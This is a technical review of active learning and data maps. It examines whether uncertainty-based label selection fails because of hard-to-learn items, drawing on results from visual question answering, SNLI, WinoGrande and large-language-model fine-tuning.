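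Uncertainty-based selection does not always waste labels, as another result on WinoGrande shows. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on a random 1% of the data and used it to find the third of the dataset it was least sure about. Training on that third gave 75.7% accuracy, 2.4 points better than random selection. They selected the items all at once, without the usual rounds of retraining, and the dataset had few hard-to-learn items. Those are roughly the conditions in which an uncertainty rule should do well.

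A model may need some easy items in its training set to learn from difficult ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, even after random restarts. When they replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones, the model learned, and it scored higher on WinoGrande's own validation items than a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

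The SNLI results are harder to reconcile. RoBERTa-large did slightly better when trained on the hardest third than on a random third, but DistilRoBERTa scored 29 points lower. Bishnu and Gondoputro found several wrong labels among the hard items and suspect that they partly caused the drop. The re-annotation figures above imply that SNLI has about 31,000 mislabelled or ambiguous items. Even if all of them were in the hardest third, they would make up only 17% of it, which seems too few to explain the whole drop.

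DistilRoBERTa's final training accuracy on the hardest third was 57%, so the smaller model could not fit even the items it was trained on. The procedures also differed. Swayamdipta and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each subset and reported the best of three SNLI runs, whereas Bishnu and Gondoputro report one figure per subset and describe no tuning. Each team also ranked the items with its own model, so their hardest thirds contain different items.

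The mixtures that Bishnu and Gondoputro tried give more reason to worry about hard items. A mixture of half hard and half ambiguous items gave 40% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. A mixture of half easy and half ambiguous items gave 88%.

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) reports similar tests on data written by large language models. Models trained on subsets of difficult synthetic items generally did poorly, but so did models trained on the synthetic items with the highest confidence. Models trained on high-confidence human-written items still did well. The usefulness of a region of the map seems to depend on the source of the data as well as on the model.

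### What a map cannot settle

A data map requires a label for every item on it and a model trained on those items, so a developer cannot use one to decide which items to label. Karamcheti and colleagues used maps to examine the items their selection rules had chosen, and other researchers have tried to predict an item's map region before labelling it.

The map also depends on the model. When Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI with weaker models, the same regions appeared but were less distinct, and some items changed region. Even with one model on WinoGrande, the measures were fairly stable but far from identical between training runs with different random seeds, with a correlation of about 0.75 or higher. Lago and colleagues compared RoBERTa with three other models, one of them built on Llama-3.1-8B, on a sentiment dataset. Most items kept roughly the same position, but the synthetic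 items shifted in a pattern that suggested some were easier for particular architectures.

Training length can change an item's position on the data map because a network can memorise wrong labels. Suppose a model assigns a wrong recorded label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95 over five epochs. After two epochs, gold-label confidence is 0.08 and variability is 0.03, so the item looks hard to learn. After five, confidence is 0.42 and variability is 0.35, so it looks ambiguous. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a run stopped early correlated well with variability from a full run, so training length may have little effect on most items. The effect would be largest for items the model memorises late.

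For anyone auditing a label budget, the map's biggest weakness is that it does not distinguish a wrong label from a skill the model lacks. The items about the man in the beached canoe and the word on the black car would both have low confidence and low variability, but correcting the label would fix only the first.

The model's confidence in its top answer can help distinguish these two cases. The model was confident of a different answer about the canoe, whereas a model that cannot read should be unsure about the word. But a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can also be confidently wrong, so this method will sometimes give the wrong result.

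### V-information and forgetting counts

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an item's input helps a model predict its label. V stands for the family of models in question. They fine-tune one model normally and another on the same labels with every input left blank, so the second can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information of an item is

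PVI(x → y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | blank)

where y is the recorded label, the first probability comes from the normal model and the second from the blank-input model. The result is in bits.

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so the blank-input model gives each a probability of about one third. If the normal model gives the recorded label 0.9, PVI is about 1.4 bits. If it gives the recorded label 0.01, PVI is about −5.1 bits, which means the prediction was worse with the input than without it.

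Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test items with the lowest PVI for BERT-base, another language model. One pairs a description of a woman laughing with the claim that she is not laughing. The dataset wrongly records that the claim follows, and the item's PVI is −7.9. Another pairs a description of women enjoying a game of table tennis with the claim that they are playing ping pong. The dataset correctly records that this claim follows, but the PVI is even lower, at −8.7. The model gave the right answer a probability of less than 0.1%, presumably because it had not learned that table tennis and ping pong are the same game. Like the data map, PVI therefore does not distinguish mislabeled items from correctly labeled items that the model has not learned.

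PVI largely duplicates the map's confidence axis. On a map of SNLI test items, it tracked gold-label confidence closely, and hard-to-learn items had the lowest average PVI. It has no equivalent of variability. Its advantage is that it allows comparisons between datasets. On three datasets, including one with a different number of labels, models began to get items wrong at about the same PVI, roughly 0.5 bits. The average PVI over all items also measures how difficult the dataset is for the model.

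PVI normally describes held-out items, whereas a data map usually describes training items. A low PVI shows that a model trained on other items failed to predict the label, but not that it would still fail after training on the item itself. A few examples that mention both names might teach the model that table tennis is ping pong, so an item that depends on that fact may not be unlearnable in the sense used here.

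Forgetting counts are an older, cruder measure. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often a model classifies an item correctly and then gets it wrong the next time they check. In the first table above, the ambiguous item has two of these forgetting events. The easy item has none, and neither does the hard-to-learn item, because the model never got it right. To separate these two cases, Toneva and colleagues rank items that the model never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

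They tested the measure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After they randomly changed 20% of the labels, the images the model forgot most often were ones with changed labels. The model forgot every image with a changed label at least once or never learned it. The number of times each image was forgotten had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds.

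Toneva and colleagues also retrained the model after removing images, and found they could discard the 30% of CIFAR-10 that it forgot least without losing accuracy. When they removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking, removing more-forgotten images generally did more damage. But the damage shrank again for the most-forgotten images, which suggests that some of them were harming the model. This fits the mixed results from data maps. Difficult items can be the most valuable in a dataset, but past some level of difficulty many are useless or harmful. With either measure, finding that level requires retraining.

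### Large language models

Large language models usually write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have had to adapt these measures. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, studied models that had finished fine-tuning on example answers. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option, and asked the model five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model was right in less than 20% of the runs, which means in none of the five.

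Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned. This test fits the definition of an unlearnable item better than a map's average over epochs does, because it checks the model after training has converged. It may miss many items on which the model is only guessing, because a model guessing independently among four options would get all five guesses wrong only about 24% of the time.

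Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes:

- The original model lacked knowledge that the example depends on.
- The original model was confident of a different answer.
- The training examples contradicted one another.
- Later examples overwrote what the model had learned from earlier ones.
- The model had too little training on rare or complex patterns.

To separate these, they used measurements that a data map does not include. For example, they questioned the model before fine-tuning to find out what it already knew, and searched the training data for similar examples with conflicting answers.

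They then tried to remedy these causes. For both missing knowledge and confident wrong answers, they gathered documents about the relevant facts, continued the model's general training on them and repeated the fine-tuning. Where knowledge was missing, accuracy rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial benchmarks, while fine-tuning for longer helped only slightly. Where the model had been confident of a different answer, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points on other benchmarks. For contradictory examples, they removed those that another language model judged wrong and put the remaining conflicting examples in separate training batches, which added 2.5 to 2.9 points.

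The size of the first gain suggests that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem and that more labels of the same kind would not fix it. But most of the reported results are overall accuracy, which could rise for other reasons. A count of the unlearned examples each remedy fixed would be better evidence.

Unlearnable items have a different effect in reinforcement learning. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The item wastes computing time, but it doesn't push the model towards a bad label, which it could do in ordinary supervised training.

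Before training, Pikus and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem from the model and selected the 10% of problems it failed most often. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on these beat training on a random 10% for all four models they tried. The margin was nearly 5 points for two Qwen3 models and about 1 point for Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper explains the gain with a "learnable percentage", the share of training steps in which some answers to a problem were right and others wrong. For the smaller Qwen3 model, it was 34% on the hardest problems and 19% on randomly selected ones. The learnable percentage is closer to a data map's variability than to its confidence, because it depends on mixed results rather than on failure. Even on the hardest problems, about two thirds of the steps taught the model nothing because the answers were all right or all wrong, and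 the figures do not show how many steps were of each kind.

Like a data map, this method needs the correct answers before it can rank the problems. It was also applied to favourable material, since school maths problems normally have one correct answer that anyone can check. The hardest tenth of them therefore probably contains few items like the question about what is on the shelf.

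## Visual question answering: where the label budget went

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. The best-known evidence that uncertainty-based selection wastes labels comes from this task, although an early study of the task reported that the method succeeded.

### An early success

In *Active Learning for Visual Question Answering*, Lin and Parikh (2017) used two versions of a large dataset of human-written questions. The newer version, VQA v2.0 or VQA-2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image does badly. Their model chose among the 1,000 most common answers. It began with 50,000 randomly chosen questions and received 2,000 more in each of 50 rounds.

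Three selection rules beat random selection by similar margins: entropy, BALD and a "goal-driven" rule, which estimates how much a label would reveal about the answers to a given set of test questions. On the older version of the dataset, random selection needed 88,000 answers to reach 51% accuracy, while the rules needed 64,000, or 27.3% fewer. On VQA-2, the rules needed 19.0% fewer answers to reach 46% accuracy.

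These savings depended on a large training set. When Lin and Parikh started with 2,000 to 20,000 questions, the rules began to beat random selection only at around 30,000 to 50,000 labels. Entropy's results also fluctuated more than BALD's in these runs.

Lin and Parikh foresaw that a model might be uncertain about a question only because it lacks the capacity to capture the answer. They expected BALD to skip such questions, because it measures how much a label should change the model. But BALD and entropy shared 83% of their choices, so BALD can't have skipped many of the questions that entropy selected. Each rule shared about 27% of its choices with random selection, close to the 25% expected by chance.

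In another test, Lin and Parikh (2017) kept every type of question in the pool but scored the models only on yes/no questions. The goal-driven rule beat random selection, but entropy and BALD did poorly because they tended to choose harder, open-ended questions. Entropy and BALD did save labels when the test covered all question types.

### Four datasets, five models and seven rules

Karamcheti and colleagues tested more models and datasets four years later.

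| Dataset | Training questions | Pool size used | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,411 | 5,000 | 20 |
| VQA-Food | 4,082 | 4,000 | 20 |
| VQA-2 | 411,272 | 400,000 | 3,130 |
| GQA | 943,000 | 900,000 | 1,842 |

The questions in VQA-2 were written by people, while those in GQA are synthetic and require several steps of reasoning, such as "what is inside the bottle the glasses are to the right of?" VQA-Sports and VQA-Food are subsets of VQA-2 in which every answer is one of 20 common sports or foods. Many earlier successes of active learning came from tasks with fewer than 20 classes, so these subsets show whether the selection rules fail only when there are thousands of possible answers.

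The team kept only VQA-2 questions whose answers appear at least nine times, which reduced the training set from about 444,000 questions to 411,000. The discarded questions probably included many that ask for an unusual word or name on a sign, so the pool may have held fewer unlearnable items than the raw dataset.

Two of the five models were logistic regressions, one using features of the whole image and the other using features of detected objects. The third, LSTM-CNN, resembles the network that Lin and Parikh used. The fourth, BUTD (Bottom-Up Top-Down Attention), gives more weight to the detected objects that matter for the question. The fifth, LXMERT, is a larger network pretrained on paired images and text. Its public version had already trained on questions from VQA-2 and GQA, so it had seen many of the answers that active learning was supposed to acquire. The team therefore obtained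 a copy pretrained without those questions.

Karamcheti and colleagues list eight methods, including a random baseline. The other seven are least confidence, entropy, dropout entropy, BALD and three versions of core-set selection. Seed sets ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each batch was 10% of it. They skipped core-set selection for LXMERT and for some of the GQA tests because it took too long.

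### Results by dataset

On VQA-Sports, with a seed set of 500 questions, least confidence was slightly more sample-efficient than random selection for LSTM-CNN, while the other rules matched random selection or did worse. All the rules matched random selection for BUTD and did worse for LXMERT. The results on VQA-Food were similar, and least confidence with LSTM-CNN was again the only combination that beat random selection. LSTM-CNN had the highest training variance of the five models, so its small gains may be noise.

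On VQA-2, Karamcheti and colleagues used seed sets of 40,000 and 200,000 questions. The selection rules did relatively better with the larger set, but none beat random selection with either. On GQA, with a seed set of 90,000, they matched random selection or did slightly worse. Results for the two logistic regressions were broadly similar on the datasets where the paper reports them.

This conflicts with the 2017 result. Karamcheti and colleagues cite Lin and Parikh as having found that selection methods struggle to beat random choice, but Lin and Parikh reported clear savings, including on VQA-2 with a similar network. The experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

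- Lin and Parikh added 2,000 questions at a time, and Karamcheti and colleagues added 40,000.
- Lin and Parikh used 50 dropout samples to estimate uncertainty, and Karamcheti and colleagues used ten.
- Lin and Parikh's model had 1,000 possible answers instead of 3,130.

Batch size is a plausible cause. Lin and Parikh updated their model 20 times while collecting as many labels as the later study collected in a single batch, so their rules had many more chances to stop selecting questions that were no longer useful. An experiment that changed only the batch size would test this.

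A third study, *Single-Modal Entropy based Active Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021), offers some support. It also used VQA-2 with a seed set of 40,000 and batches of 40,000. Random selection did better than entropy in the early rounds and worse in the late ones, and three newer selection methods performed about as well as both. Least confidence did poorly, as did a rule that compares the model's top two answers. Kim and colleagues suspect that these two rules did poorly because there are so many possible answers and a few common ones dominate the top predictions. The two teams that used batches of 40,000 therefore found little or no benefit from established rules, while the team that used batches of 2,000 found a clear benefit.

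### What the rules bought

To find out where the labels went, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and drew a data map. They sorted the items into four buckets using only the model's confidence in the gold label.

| Bucket | Gold-label confidence |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 or more |
| Medium | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Impossible | below 0.25 |

Least confidence and BALD selected a large proportion of "impossible" items in the early rounds, and concentrated on easier items only once the impossible ones began to run out. Random selection drew from each bucket in proportion to its size throughout, so its early picks included more items the model could learn.

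In the map of VQA-2 for BUTD, 25% to 30% of items have both low confidence and low variability. In a pool of 400,000, that is 100,000 to 120,000 questions. A selection rule that preferred these questions could fill 2.5 to 3 batches of 40,000 with them.

However, the rules can't have selected only these items. If one had, its training set after a random seed set and three batches would contain 40,000 to 60,000 questions from outside the corner, compared with 112,000 to 120,000 under random selection. Lin and Parikh found that accuracy rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, if the model learned nothing from the corner items, its accuracy would be about 4 to 5 points lower than with random selection. But the rules stayed close to random selection on VQA-2. This means that the rules selected a mixture, the model learned something from the difficult items, or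 the rules made better choices among the rest.

"Impossible" is also too strong a name for the lowest bucket. With 3,130 possible answers, a model could give the recorded answer a probability of 0.2, give every other answer less, and be right every time. VQA-2 collected ten human answers per question, but Karamcheti and colleagues trained their models as if each question had one correct answer. If people split between "couch", "sofa" and several other words, a model that predicted the split perfectly would still have low gold-label confidence. So some of the "impossible" items may be questions that the model answers acceptably.

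### The groups of difficult questions

Karamcheti and colleagues found two groups of hard-to-learn questions in VQA-2 and two more in GQA.

| Group | Dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in the image | VQA-2 | "What is the word on the wall?" |
| Outside knowledge | VQA-2 | "What is the symbol on the hood often associated with?" |
| Several right answers (underspecified) | GQA | "what is the person wearing?" |
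| Several steps of reasoning | GQA | Naming the vehicle on a road that the question identifies only by a box beside it |

They then examined 100 random hard-to-learn items from both VQA-2 and GQA, and assigned every one to a group already found in its dataset. This led them to call the items collective outliers and to reject labelling errors as the main explanation, since they consider such errors too rare in these datasets to account for so much of the map.

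A perfect score should raise some doubt about the categories. "What is the person wearing?" has several acceptable answers, but so do many questions that models learn well. Unlike Swayamdipta and colleagues, who also relabelled unflagged items, the team reports no matching check of easy items, so it is unclear how many of them would have fitted the same groups. The 2021 paper also gives no count for each group, so it is unclear how much of the budget went to questions that require reading text and how much to those that require outside knowledge.

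A rough calculation makes the VQA-2 result look even more surprising. Lin and Parikh counted 167,499 yes/no questions in the dataset's training set, about 41% of the questions that Karamcheti and colleagues kept. If few of the hard-to-learn items are yes/no questions, 42% to 51% of the remaining questions must require text reading or outside knowledge, which is a lot for a dataset of general questions about photographs. Perhaps many yes/no questions also fall into these groups, or Karamcheti's team interpreted "outside knowledge" broadly.

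### Removing the difficult items

To test whether the rules failed because they selected difficult items, Karamcheti and colleagues removed such items from the pool and repeated the selection runs. They multiplied each item's gold-label confidence by its variability and removed the items with the lowest products. After they removed half the pool, the rules were up to two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still when they removed 10%.

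The result supports their explanation, but the product also removes items that are very easy. These invented examples show why.

| Item | Gold-label confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the model cannot read | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong prediction | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| Very easy question | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Difficult question, sometimes predicted | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
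| Question learned during training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |

The very easy question would leave the pool before the difficult question that the model sometimes predicts. The counts for the whole pool are consistent with this. Half the pool is 200,000 items, but the low corner of the map contains only 100,000 to 120,000, so at least 40% of the removed items must have come from elsewhere. Many of those were probably easy.

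Removing easy items should not by itself give uncertainty rules an advantage. Those rules already mostly avoid easy items, whereas random selection wastes labels on them, so random selection should benefit more from their removal. But removing them meant that the experiment changed two things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the gain.

The way the gain grew also doesn't quite fit the explanation. Removing 25% of the pool takes out 100,000 items, about as many as the corner contains. If the product had removed the corner first, most of the gain should have appeared by then, but the gain was larger at 50%. Easy items may have taken up part of the first 25%, leaving many corner items in place, or items outside the corner may also have been making the rules perform worse. Two further runs, one removing only the lowest-confidence items and the other only the easiest,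 would help distinguish these possibilities.

Because the test relies on a data map of the whole pool, Karamcheti and colleagues present it only as a tool for analysis.

### Other reasons the rules may have failed

Karamcheti and colleagues noticed that increasing the number of labelled questions in VQA-2 from 200,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2%. This led them to suspect a problem in the underlying data, but ordinary diminishing returns could also explain it.

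A curve this flat leaves a selection rule little room to improve on random selection. If random selection gains about one point from the next 100,000 labels and another from the 100,000 after that, a rule twice as efficient would lead by one point at most. Differences between training runs could easily hide that lead, so the failure with a seed set of 200,000 is weak evidence against the rules. The failure with 40,000 is more informative because accuracy had further to rise.

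The small datasets are a bigger problem for the explanation, because VQA-Sports and VQA-Food contain fewer hard-to-learn items than VQA-2, yet the rules failed on them too. Karamcheti and colleagues reply that the rules still favoured the more difficult items available, including those of medium difficulty, and that these also harmed performance. This broadens the original claim. The model does learn items of medium difficulty to some extent, so if labelling too many of them is enough to cancel the benefit of selection, the failure does not require unlearnable items.

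A poor starting model may explain these results better. Lin and Parikh's rules needed 30,000 to 50,000 labels before they beat random selection, while the small datasets contain at most about 5,400 questions in total. The comparison is inexact because the small datasets have only 20 possible answers, which should make them easier to learn. Karamcheti and colleagues also tried larger seed sets to guard against a poor start, but even half of VQA-Sports is only 2,500 questions.

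Another explanation is that the scores treat different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Two members of the 2021 team had proposed this in Jedoui, Krishna and colleagues (2019), *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs*. They studied models that write out an answer instead of choosing from a list. If a dog in a photograph wears glasses, such a model may divide its probability among "glasses", "a pair of glasses" and "spectacles". Entropy is then high even though all three wordings mean the same thing. Selecting by least confidence, entropy or a comparison of the top two answers was almost no better than selecting at random. With 30% of the data labelled, entropy scored 100.5 and random selection 100.1 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely generated text matches reference answers.

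The selected questions fit this explanation. The rule that compares the top two answers kept choosing "where" questions with long answers. It chose questions answered "near the tall buildings" and "by the buildings" when the training set already contained six paraphrases. A model can learn these questions, but labeling them wastes budget because they are redundant.

Jedoui and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty in an internal representation where paraphrases lie close together, and reported that this made labels up to five times as cost-efficient. Most of that gain came from the extra training used to bring paraphrases together, rather than from choosing better questions. Their full method scored 118.7 on CIDEr, while random selection with the same training scored 116.7 and passed the ordinary rules' final score after the first round of labelling. Selection alone added about two points,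 so paraphrases explain only a modest part of what the ordinary rules lost, at least in this experiment.

Kim and colleagues reported a larger gain from a different uncertainty rule, without removing any outliers. Their model predicts each answer once from the question alone and once from the image alone. The rule adds the entropies of these two predictions, a measure of how much they differ, and the entropy of the full model's prediction. The best existing rule reached 61.59% accuracy on VQA-2 with 400,000 labels, and theirs reached similar accuracy with 280,000, about 30% fewer.

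This result, if it holds, is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearnable items make uncertainty rules fail. A model that cannot read cannot work out the first word from the question about the black car alone or from the picture alone. Both entropies should then be high, and the rule should select many such questions. Kim and colleagues did not examine which questions it selected, so this is a guess.

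There are also reasons to doubt the size of their gain. With 400,000 labels, their rule reached 63.31% and the best existing rule 61.59%, while training on the full set gave 63.52%. The full set has about 444,000 questions, so any two selections of 400,000 share at least 89% of their items. The last 44,000 labels would have added 0.2 points for their rule and 1.9 for the other, which is implausible if only the selection differed. Kim and colleagues also chose the weights in their score through an extensive search, which a real project could not do without already having labels.

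The buckets show fairly clearly that the rules selected many items that the models predicted badly. The removal test gives some reason to think these items made the rules perform worse on VQA-2, but large batches, a poor starting model and redundant questions could each have contributed, and none of these studies separates their effects.

### Questions that newer models can answer

The strongest model in the 2021 study dates from 2019. Newer vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder, can read much of the text that older ones could not. *Molmo2* (2026), a report on a family of openly released models, compares several vision-language models on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs), DocVQA (questions about documents), and VQA-2 itself. The table gives scores in percent.

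| Model | TextVQA | DocVQA | VQA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 85.7 | 93.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

For comparison, Kim and colleagues' model reached 63.5% on VQA-2 after training on the full dataset. If 25% to 30% of the questions were still beyond every model, no score could go much above 75%. A score of 87% therefore suggests that newer models can answer many of the questions in the map's hard-to-learn region. The comparison is rough because the map describes training questions and the score comes from validation questions.

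More difficult text remains a problem on other reading tests. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 920 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, a general test of text reading, and GPT-5 scored 810. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for reading text that scored 88.8% on OCRBench but only 65.9% in English and 61.3% in Chinese on OCRBench v2, a larger successor. It still ranked first among the models compared on v2. The two benchmarks together also cover locating text, extracting information and visual reasoning, so the lower v2 scores do not measure reading alone. Most current models can probably now learn to read a short word on the side of a car, but some text in cluttered or unusual images may still be unlearnable.

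Models have improved less evenly on questions that require outside knowledge. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 30,000 questions that combine an image with facts from Wikipedia. Some of those facts appear only in other images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 models they tested without access to outside sources, at 57.1%. When they supplied the exact sentence or image containing the answer, accuracy exceeded 90%.

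Ma and colleagues also gave the models only the names of the people or things in the picture. Accuracy rose by about 39% on the two types of question whose missing facts are textual. The models apparently already contained many of these facts but had failed to identify what the picture showed. Accuracy rose by about 1% on questions whose answers appear only in another image, such as what somebody wore at a particular event.

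These questions are meant to be difficult, so the low scores do not imply that current models fail on VQA-2's simpler knowledge questions, but they do show what kind of knowledge question is likely to stay unlearnable. A model learns almost nothing about what one person wore from a label for what someone else wore at another event, and learning the word on one car does little to help it predict the word on another. Based on the scores with evidence supplied, a search tool would probably help far more than additional labels of this kind.

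Multi-step questions probably belong to the groups that have shrunk. Some of the questions from Ma and colleagues require a model to find a fact and then return to the picture to locate the right person or object. The high scores with evidence supplied suggest that models can usually do this when they have the fact. Accuracy was still about 9% lower when a question required models to connect two images than when it asked directly about the image containing the answer, even with that image supplied. GQA's questions need no outside facts, so current models may well answer many of the ones that BUTD and LXMERT could not, though these results do not test that directly.

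Underspecified questions should change the least. Even a model that identifies every object on the shelf cannot predict which one the annotator named. Results in *Molmo2* may hint at this. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Molmo2-8B on tests about diagrams and charts, but 13 points lower on VQA-2. The larger model seems unlikely to be that much worse at ordinary photographs. It may give reasonable answers that differ from the recorded ones, while Molmo2-8B may have learned the annotators' preferred style of answer.

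A developer who repeated the 2021 experiment with one of these models would therefore probably find fewer reading questions at the top of an entropy ranking and a larger share of questions with several right answers. BALD would then have an advantage over entropy, provided BALD's estimates were accurate. It would help less with questions about obscure events, where the members of an ensemble might each assign high probability to a different wrong answer.

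## Do unlearnable items cause the failure? Tests on text and on noisy labels

In visual question answering, uncertainty-based selection beat random selection after researchers removed difficult items from the pool, but they also removed some very easy items. Snijders and colleagues tried the removal test on text. Other researchers have instead added bad labels to clean data to see whether these make selection rules fail.

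### A pool of sentence pairs from three sources

Snijders and colleagues built a pool of 60,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, with a third each from SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. ANLI's writers tried to produce pairs that would fool a model, while people and a language model produced WANLI together. They also tested every model on MNLI, which was not in the pool.

They trained RoBERTa-large with five random seeds, growing its training set from 500 pairs to 4,000. The selection rules were dropout entropy, BALD and discriminative active learning, which selects items to make the labelled set indistinguishable from the rest of the pool. Dropout entropy and BALD used four dropout passes per item, compared with ten in the 2021 study of image questions, so BALD's scores were probably quite noisy.

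No rule consistently beat random selection, either on the mixed pool or on each source alone. On single sources, every rule finished within 1.2 points of random selection, so the rules there mostly failed to help rather than doing harm.

The order of selection also differed between the studies. In the image study, the rules selected "impossible" items first and easier ones later. On the mixed text pool, dropout entropy and BALD started with easy pairs and moved towards hard and impossible ones. Snijders and colleagues used a seed set of less than 1% of the pool, while the image study began with at least 5%. They suggest that a model trained on so few labels is poorly calibrated, so its confidence is a bad guide to difficulty until it has been trained on more.

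Part of the pattern may come from the data map. Snijders and colleagues drew it with a model trained on all 60,000 pairs, whereas the model that selected pairs never had more than 4,000. They point out that a pair that looks easy on the map may have been hard for the model with less data. If the timing is real, though, it offers a way to check the explanation, because rules that lose by selecting hard items should lose ground in the later rounds but not the early ones.

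### Scores before and after removal

For the removal test, Snijders and colleagues scored each pair by the product of its confidence and variability, as in the image study, and dropped the lowest-scoring 25% from each source. They then repeated the experiment on the remaining 45,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent after 4,000 labels, before and after the removal.

| Test set | Random | Dropout entropy | BALD | Discriminative |
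|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3 → 85.9 | 84.3 → 85.9 | 85.8 → 86.3 | 85.3 → 84.3 |
| ANLI | 37.9 → 37.8 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 36.1 → 36.9 | 37.3 → 37.8 |
| WANLI | 67.2 → 67.7 | 66.3 → 67.4 | 65.9 → 68.4 | 68.1 → 68.0 |
| MNLI | 74.4 → 74.2 | 75.6 → 77.8 | 74.3 → 75.8 | 76.6 → 74.6 |

Relative to random selection, dropout entropy gained 2.4 points on MNLI and BALD gained 2.0 on WANLI. Across both uncertainty rules, seven of the eight gaps moved in the rule's favour, and the average gain over all eight was 1.1 points. Random selection's own score changed by at most 0.6 points on any test set. The removed pairs therefore hardly affected training when they appeared in their ordinary proportion, as one would expect if the harm comes from selecting too many of them.

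The individual gains are hard to tell from chance. Dropout entropy's MNLI score rose from 75.6 ± 2.2 to 77.8 ± 1.3, while random selection's went from 74.4 ± 1.5 to 74.2 ± 2.3, so dropout entropy gained 2.4 points relative to random selection. The paper does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the standard error of that relative gain is about 1.7. If they are standard errors, it is about 3.8. By the same calculation, BALD's gain of 2.0 on WANLI has a standard error of 1.1 or 2.4.

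The results for discriminative active learning give a rough idea of how much scores move for other reasons. It selected fewer hard pairs than the uncertainty rules, so the removal should have affected it less, but its MNLI score fell by 2.0 points, almost as much as dropout entropy's rose. Dropout entropy was already 1.2 points ahead of random selection on MNLI before the removal, so its best result does not show that removal repaired a failure.

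Five runs may be too few. Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, ran one selection rule 100 times on a single dataset and averaged random draws of different sizes from those runs. With three or five runs per draw, some averages fell below random selection even though the rule's true average was above it. Averages of 50 runs were all close to the true average.

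Nobody seems to have repeated the removal test on text with that many runs, but Werner and colleagues compared selection rules on two other text datasets. Entropy ranked below random selection on both. BALD ranked slightly above random selection, and a rule that compares the model's top two answers ranked far above it. These results give some independent support for entropy's weakness on text, but not for a general failure of uncertainty rules. Werner and colleagues did not examine whether entropy had chosen unlearnable items.

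### Bad labels in two sources, demanding inference in the third

Snijders and colleagues read pairs in the impossible bucket and found problems that differed by source. In SNLI and WANLI, many pairs had a wrong label or no clearly right one. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a skier on the edge of a ramp and the second states that the skier was on the edge of the ramp, but the label is "neutral". In one WANLI pair, the first sentence denies that art is a way of life, but the second, "Art is a way of life", is labeled as following from it.

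The impossible ANLI pairs had fewer such faults. Snijders and colleagues think these pairs are difficult because they require finding the relevant facts in a long passage or reasoning about dates. In one pair, the passage places the Whitechapel murders in or near an impoverished district of London, and the model predicted with 0.83 confidence that the murdered women were impoverished. The recorded label, "neutral", is correct because the passage doesn't state whether they were.

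These are chosen examples, reported without counts, so they don't show which kind of pair the rules mostly selected. The skier and the art sentence, like the man in the canoe, got confident predictions (98% and 94%), so an uncertainty rule using that model would pass over both. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (2024) states that models always give outliers high uncertainty scores, which is too strong if outliers include errors like these. A model trained on only a few hundred labels might well have made less confident predictions for them.

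### When hard items helped

Snijders and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on sets of 4,000 pairs, drawn equally from chosen buckets of the map, to measure the effect of difficulty without any selection rule. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | SNLI | ANLI | WANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium | 86.0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| Easy, medium, hard | 85.0 | 37.8 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
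| Medium, hard | 76.3 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
| All four buckets | 79.1 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Hard, impossible | 33.6 | 34.0 | 45.9 | 32.7 |

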